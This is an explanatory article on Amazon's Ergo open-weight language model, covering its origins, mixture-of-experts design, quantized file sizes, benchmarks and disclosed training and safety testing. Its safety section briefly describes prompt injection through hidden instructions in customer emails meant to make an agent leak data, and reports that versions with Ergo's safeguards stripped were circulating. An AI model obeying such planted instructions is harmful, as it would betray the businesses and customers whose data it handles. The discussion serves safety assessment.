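# Amazon's Ergo open-weight model: design, license and benchmark results

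## What did Amazon release on December 1, 2026?

Ergo is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Amazon published it on December 1, 2026 at re:Invent, the annual Las Vegas conference of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Amazon Frontier Model Research (FMR) team made it mainly for software engineering and other office work that takes many steps. Anyone can download it, unlike the language models Amazon had sold until then. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch report, describes it as the first open-weight model that Amazon developed internally.

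Amazon released Ergo as a set of very large files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. With the files, it posted a license it wrote itself and a model card, the technical description that usually accompanies a published model. FMR also published an announcement comparing Ergo's results on twelve tests with those of twelve other models (Amazon, 2026). Customers who don't want to run the files themselves can pay to use Ergo on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, or in Kiro, Amazon's programming environment (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

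Those files hold the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time. According to Gillin (2026) in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, this reduces the computing needed while keeping the abilities of a much larger model.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and companies quote both prices and speeds per token. Ergo's context window, the number of tokens it can take into account at once, is about a million, enough for a long technical manual and a good deal of program code together. A single output can run to 128,000 tokens. Both input and output must be text. According to TrustList's *Ergo*, a directory entry based on Amazon's announcement and model card, the model does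 not accept images, screenshots or diagrams.

### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, though its license may restrict how they are used. A closed model runs on its owner's computers, and customers can only send it requests through the owner's service. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Their owners can change the price, alter the model or retire it. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model isn't affected by such changes, and can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data.

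An open-weight model is less open than ordinary open-source software. Users can download the trained weights, but not necessarily the material used to produce them. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, thinks customers want to know what data goes into a model, especially in healthcare, government and humanitarian work. According to the same article, most providers of open-weight models do not fully disclose their training data.

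Anyone can download Ergo, but its smallest version takes up 626 gigabytes, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). Running it at a useful speed is therefore practical for a company with powerful hardware but not for someone with a laptop.

American technology companies disagree about whether releasing weights is wise. Supporters expect wider access and more competition, while critics cite safety (Reuters, *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip*, 2026). Both positions rest on the fact that once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can't take them back or see what anyone does with them.

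### From Nova to Ergo

Amazon's earlier models were called Nova and, according to The Decoder, debuted in December 2024. Their technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), describes Nova Pro and Nova Lite, which process text, images, video and documents; Nova Micro, which handles only text; Canvas, which makes images; and Reel, which makes video. A year after the debut, Amazon added four more models and Nova Forge, a service that let companies add their own data early in a Nova model's training. Forge already offered one thing people want from open weights, a model fitted to their own business. But the Nova models were closed, as Faisal notes, so customers still depended on Amazon to run them.

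The reorganization that led to Ergo came two weeks after that launch, on December 17, 2025, when chief executive Andy Jassy announced changes to Amazon's AI leadership, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the memo, which Amazon published, Jassy put Peter DeSantis in charge of a new organization covering the company's largest AI models, its chip design and its quantum computing. DeSantis had been at Amazon for more than 27 years and had spent most of the previous two decades on cloud infrastructure, so he knew data centers and chips but was not a language-model researcher. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who had co-founded the robotics company Covariant and joined Amazon in 2024, took over the research side. Rohit Prasad, who had led the creation of Nova, left at the end of the year.

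The models DeSantis inherited trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Amazon acknowledged during 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a plan to catch up using Amazon's own chips, training data from its retail and logistics operations, and the merged organization's engineering resources. DeSantis gave "the coming year" as the timeline and named no benchmarks for judging success.

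By mid-2026 Amazon had stopped developing most of the main Nova line, including the high-end Premier and Omni models, Canvas and Reel, though it still supported them for existing customers. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*, which follows reporting by Business Insider, also reports that Amazon had closed an 80-person AI research site in San Francisco and was moving resources to FMR for a single new flagship model, due at re:Invent. Amazon kept a few Nova products, including Nova 2 Lite, the Forge service and Nova Act, a tool for building agents. At the time it seemed possible that the new model would also be called Nova.

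It is not entirely clear when FMR began. Faisal writes that Amazon assembled the team under DeSantis eleven months before the launch, which would be around January 2026. According to Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, gave a similar date, but for a model "production line" whose first product is Ergo rather than for the team. However, in his December 2025 memo, Jassy already referred to "our frontier model research team" and said that it builds the base model. Most likely, Abbeel took over an existing group, and the effort behind Ergo started within a few weeks of the memo, with new leaders and a new development process.

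Ergo is narrower and more open than Nova was. Amazon stopped trying to cover text, images and video at once and focused on one text model for code and long tasks.

### Why Amazon opened the weights

Amazon's official explanation is that customers asked for control. In the announcement, FMR mentions that customers want to run a model on their own hardware and customize it with their own data. DeSantis repeated this on stage and added that customers who want to move to open-weight models have few good ones to choose from, and that most of the companies behind them are Chinese. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, quotes the resulting worries as "continuity of supply, security and new regulations".

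The worry about supply makes more sense for a model's next version than for the current one, since a downloaded copy keeps working whatever happens to its maker. A company that has built its products around a Chinese model can't be sure that the next version will also be open, or that regulators will let the company use it.

Wood told Fried that there was a gap for a capable open-weight model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". RYT9's *Amazon เปิดตัวโมเดล AI แบบ open-weight พร้อมชิปเร่งความเร็วประมวลผลในงานประชุมประจำปี* summarizes an interview in which Ron Diamant, the Amazon vice president responsible for chips, said that no American company of Amazon's standing yet offered an open-weight model. Taken literally, Diamant's claim is wrong, since Fried lists Nvidia, Meta and the startups Arcee AI and Reflection as American suppliers, and Amazon's results table includes open-weight models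 from both Nvidia and Meta. Wood's claim is easier to defend because it specifies a "capable" model, and both of those models score well below Ergo on the coding tests in that table, though the figures are Amazon's own.

Amazon also designed Ergo so that businesses could keep their data to themselves, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. A company that uses a closed model sends its prompts and internal documents, which TechCrunch calls "context exhaust", to another company's computers. The privacy benefit is clearest for businesses that run Ergo on their own machines. On Bedrock, the data still goes to Amazon, although TrustList lists the service as retaining none of it.

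Amazon also has commercial reasons, which its executives emphasize less. Fried observes that Amazon can give a model away and still earn money by running it, unlike a company that only makes models. Developing the model and chips together also makes AWS an attractive place to run Ergo. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says Amazon often builds its own version of something it already sells for others. He told Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". AWS already carried more than 100 open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and it still sells access to Anthropic's. Diamant told TechCrunch that Amazon's own engineers like Claude for some work and use Ergo where time and cost per task matter most.

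There is some evidence that the demand is real. Databricks, a data-software company, reported that open-weight models handled 30.9 percent of the token traffic through one of its services in November 2026, up from 7.3 percent in July. Millward cites these figures along with a Capgemini survey in which 59 percent of senior executives said that AI spending had significantly exceeded expectations or budgets. The Databricks figures cover only one company's traffic, but the fourfold rise in four months suggests that cost was at least as strong a reason for customers to choose open weights as any concern about China.

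### The tests and the rival models

Amazon supports its case for Ergo largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models on the same work. Most of the benchmarks in the announcement consist of agentic tasks, in which a model acts in several steps, using tools and responding to their results. For example, to fix a bug, a model may have to search the code, make a change, run the tests, read the error messages and try again.

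In one of Amazon's demonstrations, Ergo used a 31-word prompt and no further human input to write a web page where a visitor can play chess against the computer. The game includes castling, en passant and the various kinds of draw. Amazon reports that the program's move counts exactly match the standard reference values, a common check on chess software. The example illustrates the kind of work involved, but because Amazon chose it, it is weak evidence of how often Ergo succeeds.

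Amazon reports many of its scores as pass@1, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt. Ergo's pass@1 on the public coding benchmark DeepSWE was 74.2, or roughly three tasks in four.

Tasks from public benchmarks circulate on the internet, so a model may have been trained on them or their solutions. To avoid this, Amazon uses FMR-Bench, an internal benchmark of held-out tasks, meaning test tasks whose data were kept out of training. The tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, from retail to chip design, and Amazon calls them the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform for customers. That claim is too strong, because holding tasks out prevents a model from memorizing the answers but doesn't stop the developer from training on similar material. DeSantis's plan for catching up relied on data from Amazon's retail and logistics operations. If Ergo's training followed that plan, Ergo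 may have been trained on Amazon-like work that its competitors were not.

Amazon labels the twelve other models as open or closed but doesn't name their makers. The table below marks two less familiar ones "Not identified."

| Model | Maker | Country | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | open-weight |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | China | open-weight |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | France | open-weight |
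| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | open-weight |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | United States | open-weight |
| Beam | not identified | not identified | open-weight |
| Inkling 2 Small | not identified | not identified | open-weight |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | closed |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | closed |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | United States | closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | closed |
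| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | United States | closed |

Amazon treats GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as the previous generation of closed models, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as the current one. The list includes no models from Google or from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight models Millward mentions as a popular choice.

Amazon's main claim is that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports. In Amazon's figures, the only open-weight model that beats Ergo on any of the seven is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Chinese. The makers of Beam and Inkling 2 Small are unidentified, but the claim holds among the models listed even if both models are American.

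## How is Ergo built, and why do some pages say 598 billion parameters?

Amazon gives Ergo's size as 1.1 trillion parameters, but the description attached to its Hugging Face page reads "Text Generation model with 598B parameters." Both numbers refer to the same files. The smaller one is almost certainly an automatic count of stored elements in a compressed version of the model, where many elements hold two parameters each. Readers can use the published file sizes to work back from 598 billion to about 1.1 trillion. The calculation depends on which parameters Amazon compressed, which is related to the model's design.

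### How a token passes through the experts

Ergo is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer normally has two parts. The attention part mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next one.

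In a dense (ordinary) transformer, most of the parameters are in the feed-forward networks, and every token uses all of them. A mixture of experts replaces each large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Ergo has 256 of these experts and uses eight per token, according to TrustList. Another expert, called the shared expert, processes every token. Developers normally quote such counts per layer, so a token gets a new set of eight at each layer with experts.

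A small component called the router selects the eight experts. It holds one vector for each of the 256 experts. To score an expert, the router multiplies the token's vector by the expert's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Only the eight experts with the highest scores process the token.

Each of the eight experts produces a new vector. The layer adds these vectors together, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and then adds the output of the shared expert. With x for the token's vector and y for the result, the formula is:

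y = S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

E₁ to E₈ are the eight chosen experts and S is the shared one. The weight g of each chosen expert is its score divided by the sum of the eight chosen scores, so the weights add up to 1. For example, if the eight scores add up to 4 and one expert has a score of 0.8, its output gets a weight of 0.2. This is the common form of the calculation, but models use different functions to turn the raw scores into positive numbers before choosing experts, and some leave out the division.

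The model can choose eight experts out of 256 in about 410 trillion ways, so it can process different tokens very differently while running only a small part of itself at a time. The shared expert is meant for patterns common to nearly all tokens, which many of the 256 would otherwise each have to learn.

The router and the experts develop their division of labor together during training. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to chemistry and another to Python, and it's often hard to describe what a particular expert does. Developers also have to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts, because the others would learn very little but still take up memory.

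### Why only 55 billion parameters are active

Eight of 256 experts is about 3 percent, but 55 billion of 1.1 trillion parameters is 5 percent. The second figure is higher because every token also uses parts of the model outside those eight experts, including attention, the shared expert, the router and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

The published figures are enough to estimate the size of these parts. Let R be the number of parameters in all the routed experts, meaning the ones the router chooses among, and let A be the number in everything else. Both are in billions. A token uses 8/256, or 1/32, of R and all of A:

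R + A = 1,100

R/32 + A = 55

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 31/32 of R as 1,045, so R is about 1,079 and A is about 21. For each token, Ergo uses roughly 34 billion parameters from the routed experts and 21 billion from the rest of the model. These results are approximate because the inputs are rounded. They don't depend on the number of layers, because R and A are totals for the whole model.

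The main benefit is less computation. As a rule of thumb, a language model does two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. That comes to about 110 billion operations per token for Ergo, compared with 2.2 trillion for a dense model of the same total size. This estimate excludes the part of attention that compares a token with earlier ones, which can require a lot of computation when the text is long.

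Ergo doesn't save memory in the same way. There is no way to know in advance which experts the next token will need, and even a short passage uses almost all of them. If the router picked experts evenly and at random, about 11 of the 256 experts in a layer would still be unused after 100 tokens, and probably none after 200. Real routing is less even, but a server that has to respond quickly still needs all 1.1 trillion parameters in memory. This is why Ergo requires data-center hardware even though it does about as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model.

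Neither number alone is a good guide to ability. A mixture of experts generally does better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but worse than a dense model of the same total size and similar training.

### Context window, output limit and text-only input

Ergo's context window is 1,048,576 (2^20) tokens. In models of this kind, the window normally has to hold the user's instructions, everything that tools return and the model's own output. An agent working on a bug gradually fills the window, because each file it opens and each test log it reads stays there unless the surrounding software removes it.

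Sources differ slightly on how much Ergo can write at once. TrustList and EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) both give 128,000 tokens, while the price-comparison page ModelIndex's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives 131,072. The larger number is 128 times 1,024, so both figures probably come from "128K", with K read as 1,000 in one case and 1,024 in the other. If Ergo writes the full 128,000 tokens, about 920,000 remain for everything before that output.

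Amazon describes Ergo as a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Services usually count those steps as output, so the answer itself may have to be shorter than the output limit.

Companies that offer Ergo can also set a smaller context window. Of the nine services that ModelIndex listed on December 3, 2026, eight offered the full window, but Featherless's stopped at 262,000 tokens, a quarter of the maximum. Servers have to store intermediate results for the tokens in the context, so a shorter window probably saves Featherless memory. A developer who chooses Ergo for its long context would therefore need to check each service's limit.

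The restriction to text matters for programming because much software has a visual side, which human developers check by looking at the screen. Ergo can read a web page's code and any error messages, but it can't use a screenshot to detect that a button covers the heading. In Amazon's chess demonstration, it wrote the code for a board it couldn't see. One workaround is to have a second model describe the screenshot to Ergo in words, but this adds a step, and the description may leave out an important detail.

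Amazon's Hugging Face page lists only English as the model's language. Users can type in other languages, but the label gives them no reason to expect equally good results.

### How Amazon fits the model into 626 gigabytes

Amazon offers Ergo in three storage formats, and TrustList gives the size of each. The BF16 version uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter and takes up 2.22 terabytes. The eight-bit MXFP8 version takes up 1.17 terabytes, and the MXFP4 version, with four bits per parameter, takes up 626 gigabytes.

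Four bits allow only 16 combinations. In MXFP4 these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. On their own, these values would be nearly useless for a language model, because most of its parameters are much closer to zero than to 0.5 and would be rounded to zero.

MXFP4 stores each parameter as a four-bit value. It divides the parameters into blocks of 32 and stores one eight-bit scale, a power of two, for each block. To recover a parameter, the software multiplies its four-bit value by the scale of its block.

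Suppose the largest parameter in a block is 0.09 and the scale is 1/64. Dividing 0.09 by the scale gives 5.76, which rounds to 6, the nearest available value. The software later reads the parameter as 6/64, or about 0.094. A parameter of −0.02 becomes −1.28 after division, rounds to −1.5 and is read back as about −0.023. A parameter of 0.003 rounds to zero. Large parameters keep their approximate size, but small ones in the same block can change a lot or become zero. Blocks are limited to 32 parameters so that one unusually large parameter can reduce the precision of only 31 others.

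A block stores 32 four-bit values and one 8-bit scale, for a total of 136 bits, or 17 bytes. That is 0.53125 bytes per parameter, just over a quarter of what BF16 needs.

The eight-bit byte is usually the smallest unit that computer hardware and file formats can store conveniently, so software packs two four-bit values into each byte. A block of 32 parameters becomes 16 bytes of packed values and one byte for the scale. A program that counts these bytes finds 17 elements where the model has 32 parameters.

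Hosting companies also use the four-bit version, not only people with limited hardware. Six of the nine offers on ModelIndex list a four-bit format, and the other three, including both from Amazon's Bedrock, list no format. Many customers who pay another company to run Ergo will therefore get the compressed model, with its rounding errors.

### Where the 598 billion comes from

Hugging Face can count a model's parameters without running it. Amazon published Ergo in the Safetensors file format, in which each file begins with a list of its arrays of numbers, including their dimensions and number types. Multiplying each array's dimensions and adding the results gives the total number of elements. For a model in BF16, this is also the number of parameters. For a model with packed four-bit values, this count is far too low unless the program corrects for the packing.

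The labels on the Hugging Face page fit this explanation. They include both "mxfp4" and "8-bit precision", which would be strange for a four-bit model unless the four-bit values are stored in eight-bit elements.

The file sizes also rule out 598 billion as the number of parameters. At two bytes each, 598 billion parameters would take up about 1.2 terabytes, but the BF16 version is 2.22 terabytes. With that many parameters, the MXFP4 version would take up about 318 gigabytes, roughly half its actual size.

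It's possible to go further and estimate how many parameters Amazon compressed. Suppose that the 626-gigabyte version contains q billion parameters in MXFP4 and n billion uncompressed parameters in a 16-bit format. Each compressed parameter accounts for 0.53125 elements and the same number of bytes. Each uncompressed one is a single element of two bytes. The element count and the file size then give two equations:

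0.53125q + n = 598

0.53125q + 2n = 626

Subtracting the first from the second gives n = 28. That leaves 570 billion bytes for the compressed parameters, and since every 17 bytes hold 32 parameters, q is about 1,073. The total is about 1,101 billion, very close to Amazon's 1.1 trillion.

These results are inferences from rounded figures, but the two larger versions can be used to check them. MXFP8 also uses one eight-bit scale for each block of 32 parameters, so each compressed parameter takes 1.03125 bytes. The table compares the estimated sizes with those TrustList lists.

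| Version | Bytes per compressed parameter | Predicted size | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 0.53125 | used in the calculation | 626 GB |
| MXFP8 | 1.03125 | 1.16 TB | 1.17 TB |
| BF16 | 2 | 2.20 TB | 2.22 TB |

Both predictions are too low by less than 1 percent. At two bytes per parameter, 2.22 terabytes corresponds to about 1,110 billion parameters. Rounding in the two starting figures could change the calculated total by only about 2 billion, so the estimate is missing something small.

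The larger versions may contain about 9 billion parameters that Amazon left out of the smallest. Or all three versions may store a few billion parameters at 32 bits, as developers sometimes do where precision is especially important. If there are 3 billion of these, the total becomes about 1,106 billion, and the predicted sizes become 1.17 and 2.22 terabytes, which match the published sizes.

The number of active parameters helps to choose between these explanations because it does not depend on file sizes. Developers who compress a mixture of experts often compress only the routed experts. If Amazon did this, the number of parameters in the routed experts, R, should equal the number of compressed parameters. For a total of 1,101 billion parameters, the routing equations put R at about 1,080 billion, compared with 1,073 billion compressed parameters. If 3 billion parameters are stored at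 32 bits, the two numbers are even closer, at 1,085 and 1,084 billion.

Amazon probably compressed the routed experts and left nearly everything else at higher precision. This would be sensible because the remaining parts process every token, so rounding errors there would affect all of the model's output. Compressing them as well would make the download only about 40 gigabytes smaller. The 32-bit explanation is less certain. Routers are a natural candidate for extra precision, but a router with 256 vectors of 8,000 numbers each has about 2 million parameters, so even a hundred of them would account for only 0.2 billion of the 3 billion.

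Whichever explanation is right, Ergo has between 1,100 and 1,110 billion parameters, and 598 billion is a count of storage elements.

### Ergo's size compared with other open-weight models

Ergo is large for an open-weight model, but it isn't the largest. The table compares it with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and with Qwen3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Amazon tested Nemotron 3 Ultra but not Qwen3.8.

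| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4% |

Qwen3.8 has 512 routed experts and one shared expert, and it uses ten of the routed experts for each token, according to HKU SPACE's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM*. That is about 2 percent of its routed experts, compared with 3 percent in Ergo. The equations used above for Ergo suggest that Qwen3.8 has about 49 billion parameters that every token uses, more than twice Ergo's 21 billion. Qwen3.8 needs more than twice as much memory as Ergo when stored in the same format, and about 70 percent more arithmetic per token.

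Nemotron 3 Ultra has the same number of active parameters as Ergo and half the total, so the two models do a similar amount of arithmetic per token with their parameters, but they use it differently. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Nemotron has 108 layers. Of these, 48 are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a fixed-size running summary of the text, whereas attention compares each token with the earlier ones individually. Another 48 are expert layers, which shrink each token's vector to a quarter of its length before the experts process it. This reduces the computation each expert needs.

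Nvidia also offers a four-bit version in the NVFP4 format. Raschka gives its size as about 330 gibibytes, or 354 gigabytes. NVFP4 uses the same 16 values as MXFP4 but has a scale for every 16 parameters, so it needs slightly more space, 0.5625 bytes per parameter. At that rate, 550 billion parameters would take only 309 gigabytes. If the difference is due to parameters that Nvidia left at 16 bits, there are about 31 billion of them, close to the estimate of 28 billion for Ergo. An automatic count of packed elements would therefore understate the parameter count of Nvidia's model too.

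Ergo and Nemotron 3 Ultra have the same number of active parameters, but that is a poor guide to how well they write software. On DeepSWE, Amazon measured 74.2 percent for Ergo and 3.7 percent for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Doubling the total number of parameters can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Differences in training probably matter much more, and a score so close to zero may also mean that Nvidia's model had trouble using the tools in Amazon's test setup.

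## What has Amazon disclosed about training and safety testing?

Amazon introduced Ergo mainly through its test scores and said much less about how it trained the model or checked its safety. Gillin reports that Amazon built Ergo from scratch, which normally means that a developer did all the training itself instead of adapting a model that another company had released. Amazon also kept the data for its FMR-Bench tasks out of training.

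When Amazon presented Ergo's benchmark results at launch, it didn't give the amount, sources or cutoff date of the training data, the hardware and computing used, or the stages of training. It also didn't say whether it had trained Ergo on the outputs of other models. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article mostly about the license and running costs, lists the model card and AWS's separate card for Bedrock as sources but reports none of these details. Developers usually put training details in a model card or technical report, so Amazon may have disclosed them there.

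### What the training details would tell users

Outsiders could estimate how much computing went into Ergo if they knew the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so its training would take about 330 billion operations per token, or 3.3 × 10²³ per trillion tokens.

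The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce the risks even if they release the weights. By the rule of thumb, Ergo would reach that threshold at about 30 trillion training tokens.

Amazon runs Ergo on its Trainium3 chips but may have used other chips to train it. Amazon trained its Nova models partly on its own chips and partly on Nvidia's.

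The cutoff date is the date of the newest material in the training data. If a programming library renamed its commands after that date, a coding model will probably keep using the old names unless someone gives it the new documentation.

Language models are usually trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good examples of answers or completed tasks. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and the training software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A coding agent, for example, might search a program, change a file and run the tests, then receive a reward if the tests pass.

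Amazon says that Ergo explores a problem, verifies its work and stops when the task is complete. Reinforcement learning is one way to train a model to do this, and a description of that training would help customers judge on which tasks Ergo will do it reliably. A model that learned to check its work only by running software tests may be less reliable at checking a legal document, for which no such test exists.

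Developers can also train a model on answers written by another model, a technique called distillation. This is cheaper than paying people to write examples, but the new model may repeat the other model's mistakes.

### Amazon's answers about Nova

Amazon has answered detailed questions about how it trained Nova. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI developers on a long list of disclosure questions, giving one point or none for each, and publishes its reasons. Its December 2025 *Amazon Transparency Report* gave Amazon 4 of the first 25 points, which concern data and computing. Amazon earned them for describing how it acquires data, how it processes data, why it generates synthetic data (data produced by a model) and whose computers it uses.

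| Subject | Ergo, at launch | Nova, in Amazon's answers to Stanford CRFM |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | FMR-Bench task data excluded | licensed, proprietary, open-source and public data, with no list of datasets |
| Amount of data | not given | withheld |
| Languages | English label on Hugging Face | more than 200, with emphasis on 15 |
| Training hardware | not given | Trainium1 and Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, with no quantities |
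| Training compute | not given | withheld |
| Stages after pretraining | not given | reinforcement learning and other training on human preferences |
| Synthetic data | not given | attack prompts for safety testing, generated by unnamed models |

Some of Amazon's answers avoided the question. When asked how much data it had used, Amazon said it did not disclose the number of tokens and instead listed the context windows of four Nova models. It also mentioned a licensing deal with the New York Times, but Stanford CRFM gave it no point because Amazon didn't make clear whether this was its only source of licensed data.

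Amazon was more specific about training on human preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to train the main model. Amazon named two algorithms: Proximal Policy Optimization, which works this way, and Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model and learns directly from the comparisons. For Nova, Amazon trained a separate reward model on examples its staff had labeled for safety and related concerns, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*.

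Stanford's question about data from a developer's own products may be the most important one for Ergo. Amazon declined to name the main sources of such data for Nova. It said it doesn't train its models on prompts sent through Bedrock, but it keeps conversations from the Nova website and uses them to develop its services, including AI models.

A list of those sources for Ergo would help outsiders judge how closely its training data resembles the FMR-Bench tasks. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that no third party has direct access to Nova's training data. If the same is true of Ergo, customers have to take Amazon's word that it kept the FMR-Bench data separate.

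Amazon has published a fuller account of training data for at least one Nova model. EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) evaluates Amazon's summary for that model, which Amazon last updated on July 27, 2026, almost eight months after releasing the model. A similar summary for Ergo would answer some of the questions about data sources, but probably not those about computing or reinforcement learning.

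AWS's general policy is too broad to show what data Amazon used to train Ergo. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, which predates Ergo and applies to AWS's generative AI services in general, says the company "may" train and test on licensed, proprietary, synthetic and open-source datasets and on publicly available content. That covers nearly every kind of data a developer could use.

### Safety tests

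The twelve benchmarks in Amazon's results table measure coding, science, machine learning and office work. None is a safety test, so the table doesn't show whether Ergo refuses harmful requests, how much it could help someone make a weapon, or whether it goes beyond its instructions when it works alone.

According to Cornelißen, Amazon states in the policy that comes with the license that it has not tested Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A company that builds a product for one of these uses would have to do the testing itself.

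Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company to evaluating new frontier models (the most advanced ones) for the most serious dangers, both during training and before deployment. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and the automation of AI research. Amazon first runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the most a model can do in each area, then evaluates the safeguards. If a model crosses a critical threshold in any area, Amazon has to add safeguards or pause deployment.

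One of the methods is an uplift study, a controlled trial in which one group of people has access to the model and another does not. If, for example, 30 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second could plan a dangerous procedure correctly, the uplift would be 10 percentage points. An uplift study is more informative than a quiz about dangerous subjects, because a model can answer many questions correctly without being much help to a person who can already search the internet.

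Amazon published a report on its use of the framework for Nova Premier, then the most capable Nova model. It combined automated tests of the model's knowledge with uplift studies, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and stress tests involving several AI agents. Amazon found measurable capabilities in all three areas but judged the model safe to release. Two outside organizations checked Amazon's results and scoring rules, with Nemesys Insights covering weapons and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covering AI research. This is weaker scrutiny than running their own tests, but it could still catch mistakes.

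It is unclear whether Amazon applied the framework to Ergo. The announcement calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model," which suggests that Amazon should have. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, which also predates Ergo, Amazon repeated that it tests new frontier models before deployment. However, companies use "frontier" loosely in marketing, and DeSantis conceded in the launch keynote that Ergo is not quite as good as the latest closed models. Amazon could therefore argue that the framework doesn't cover Ergo, but it would be better for users if it said so.

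Nvidia has published a more specific safety disclosure for an open-weight model. Its safety card for a small Nemotron 3 model describes a test covering 13 categories of harmful content. To pass, the model must score at least 95 percent overall and have no failures in the category for sexual content involving minors. Nvidia also reviews each prompt and response about suicide and self-harm individually, and runs the tests with the model's reasoning on and off. The tests cover what the model writes, so they would miss much of what could go wrong with a coding agent. But because Nvidia states the pass mark, others can repeat the test and check the result.

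### Why testing before release matters more for open weights

The owner of a closed model can correct some mistakes after release. For Nova, Amazon built one filter that checks what users send and another that checks what the model writes. Amazon Science says these filters let the company respond faster to new threats and to gaps in the model's training. If someone finds a new way to get dangerous instructions from Nova, Amazon can update the filters or, in the worst case, switch the model off.

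Amazon can't do this for copies of Ergo running on other people's computers. The only safeguards sure to come with the weights are behaviors Ergo learned in training, such as refusing certain requests. Anyone who runs the model privately has to add any other safeguards.

This affects well-meaning users too. In one of Amazon's demonstrations, Ergo sorted a weekend's worth of customer support email. Anyone can send a company an email with hidden instructions meant to make an AI agent leak data or take some other harmful action. Nova's input filter checks for this attack, called prompt injection, among other things. A company that downloads Ergo to sort email needs its own defense, and test results showing how often Ergo follows such instructions would help the company decide how strong that defense has to be.

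Users can also remove the safeguards Ergo has. The license forbids this, but on December 2, the day after the release, Cornelißen reported that modified versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. It isn't clear from Cornelißen's report how well these versions work. Developers have known for years that a fairly small amount of extra training can make a model stop refusing requests, so counting only the original model's refusals is a poor way to measure what a determined person could do with it. The first step of Amazon's framework, in which testers look for the most a model can do, is more useful for open weights, and testers should include versions they have deliberately retrained to comply.

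The main counterargument is that Ergo adds little danger if equally capable models are already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can also download, beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's table. If the comparison group in the uplift example could use Kimi and 28 percent of them succeeded, releasing Ergo would add only 2 percentage points instead of 10.

This argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence about dangerous tasks, and scores for fixing software or automating office work are not a good substitute. Using it repeatedly is also a problem, because if every developer compares its new model with the last one another developer released, each step can look small while the total keeps growing.

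## What does the license allow and forbid?

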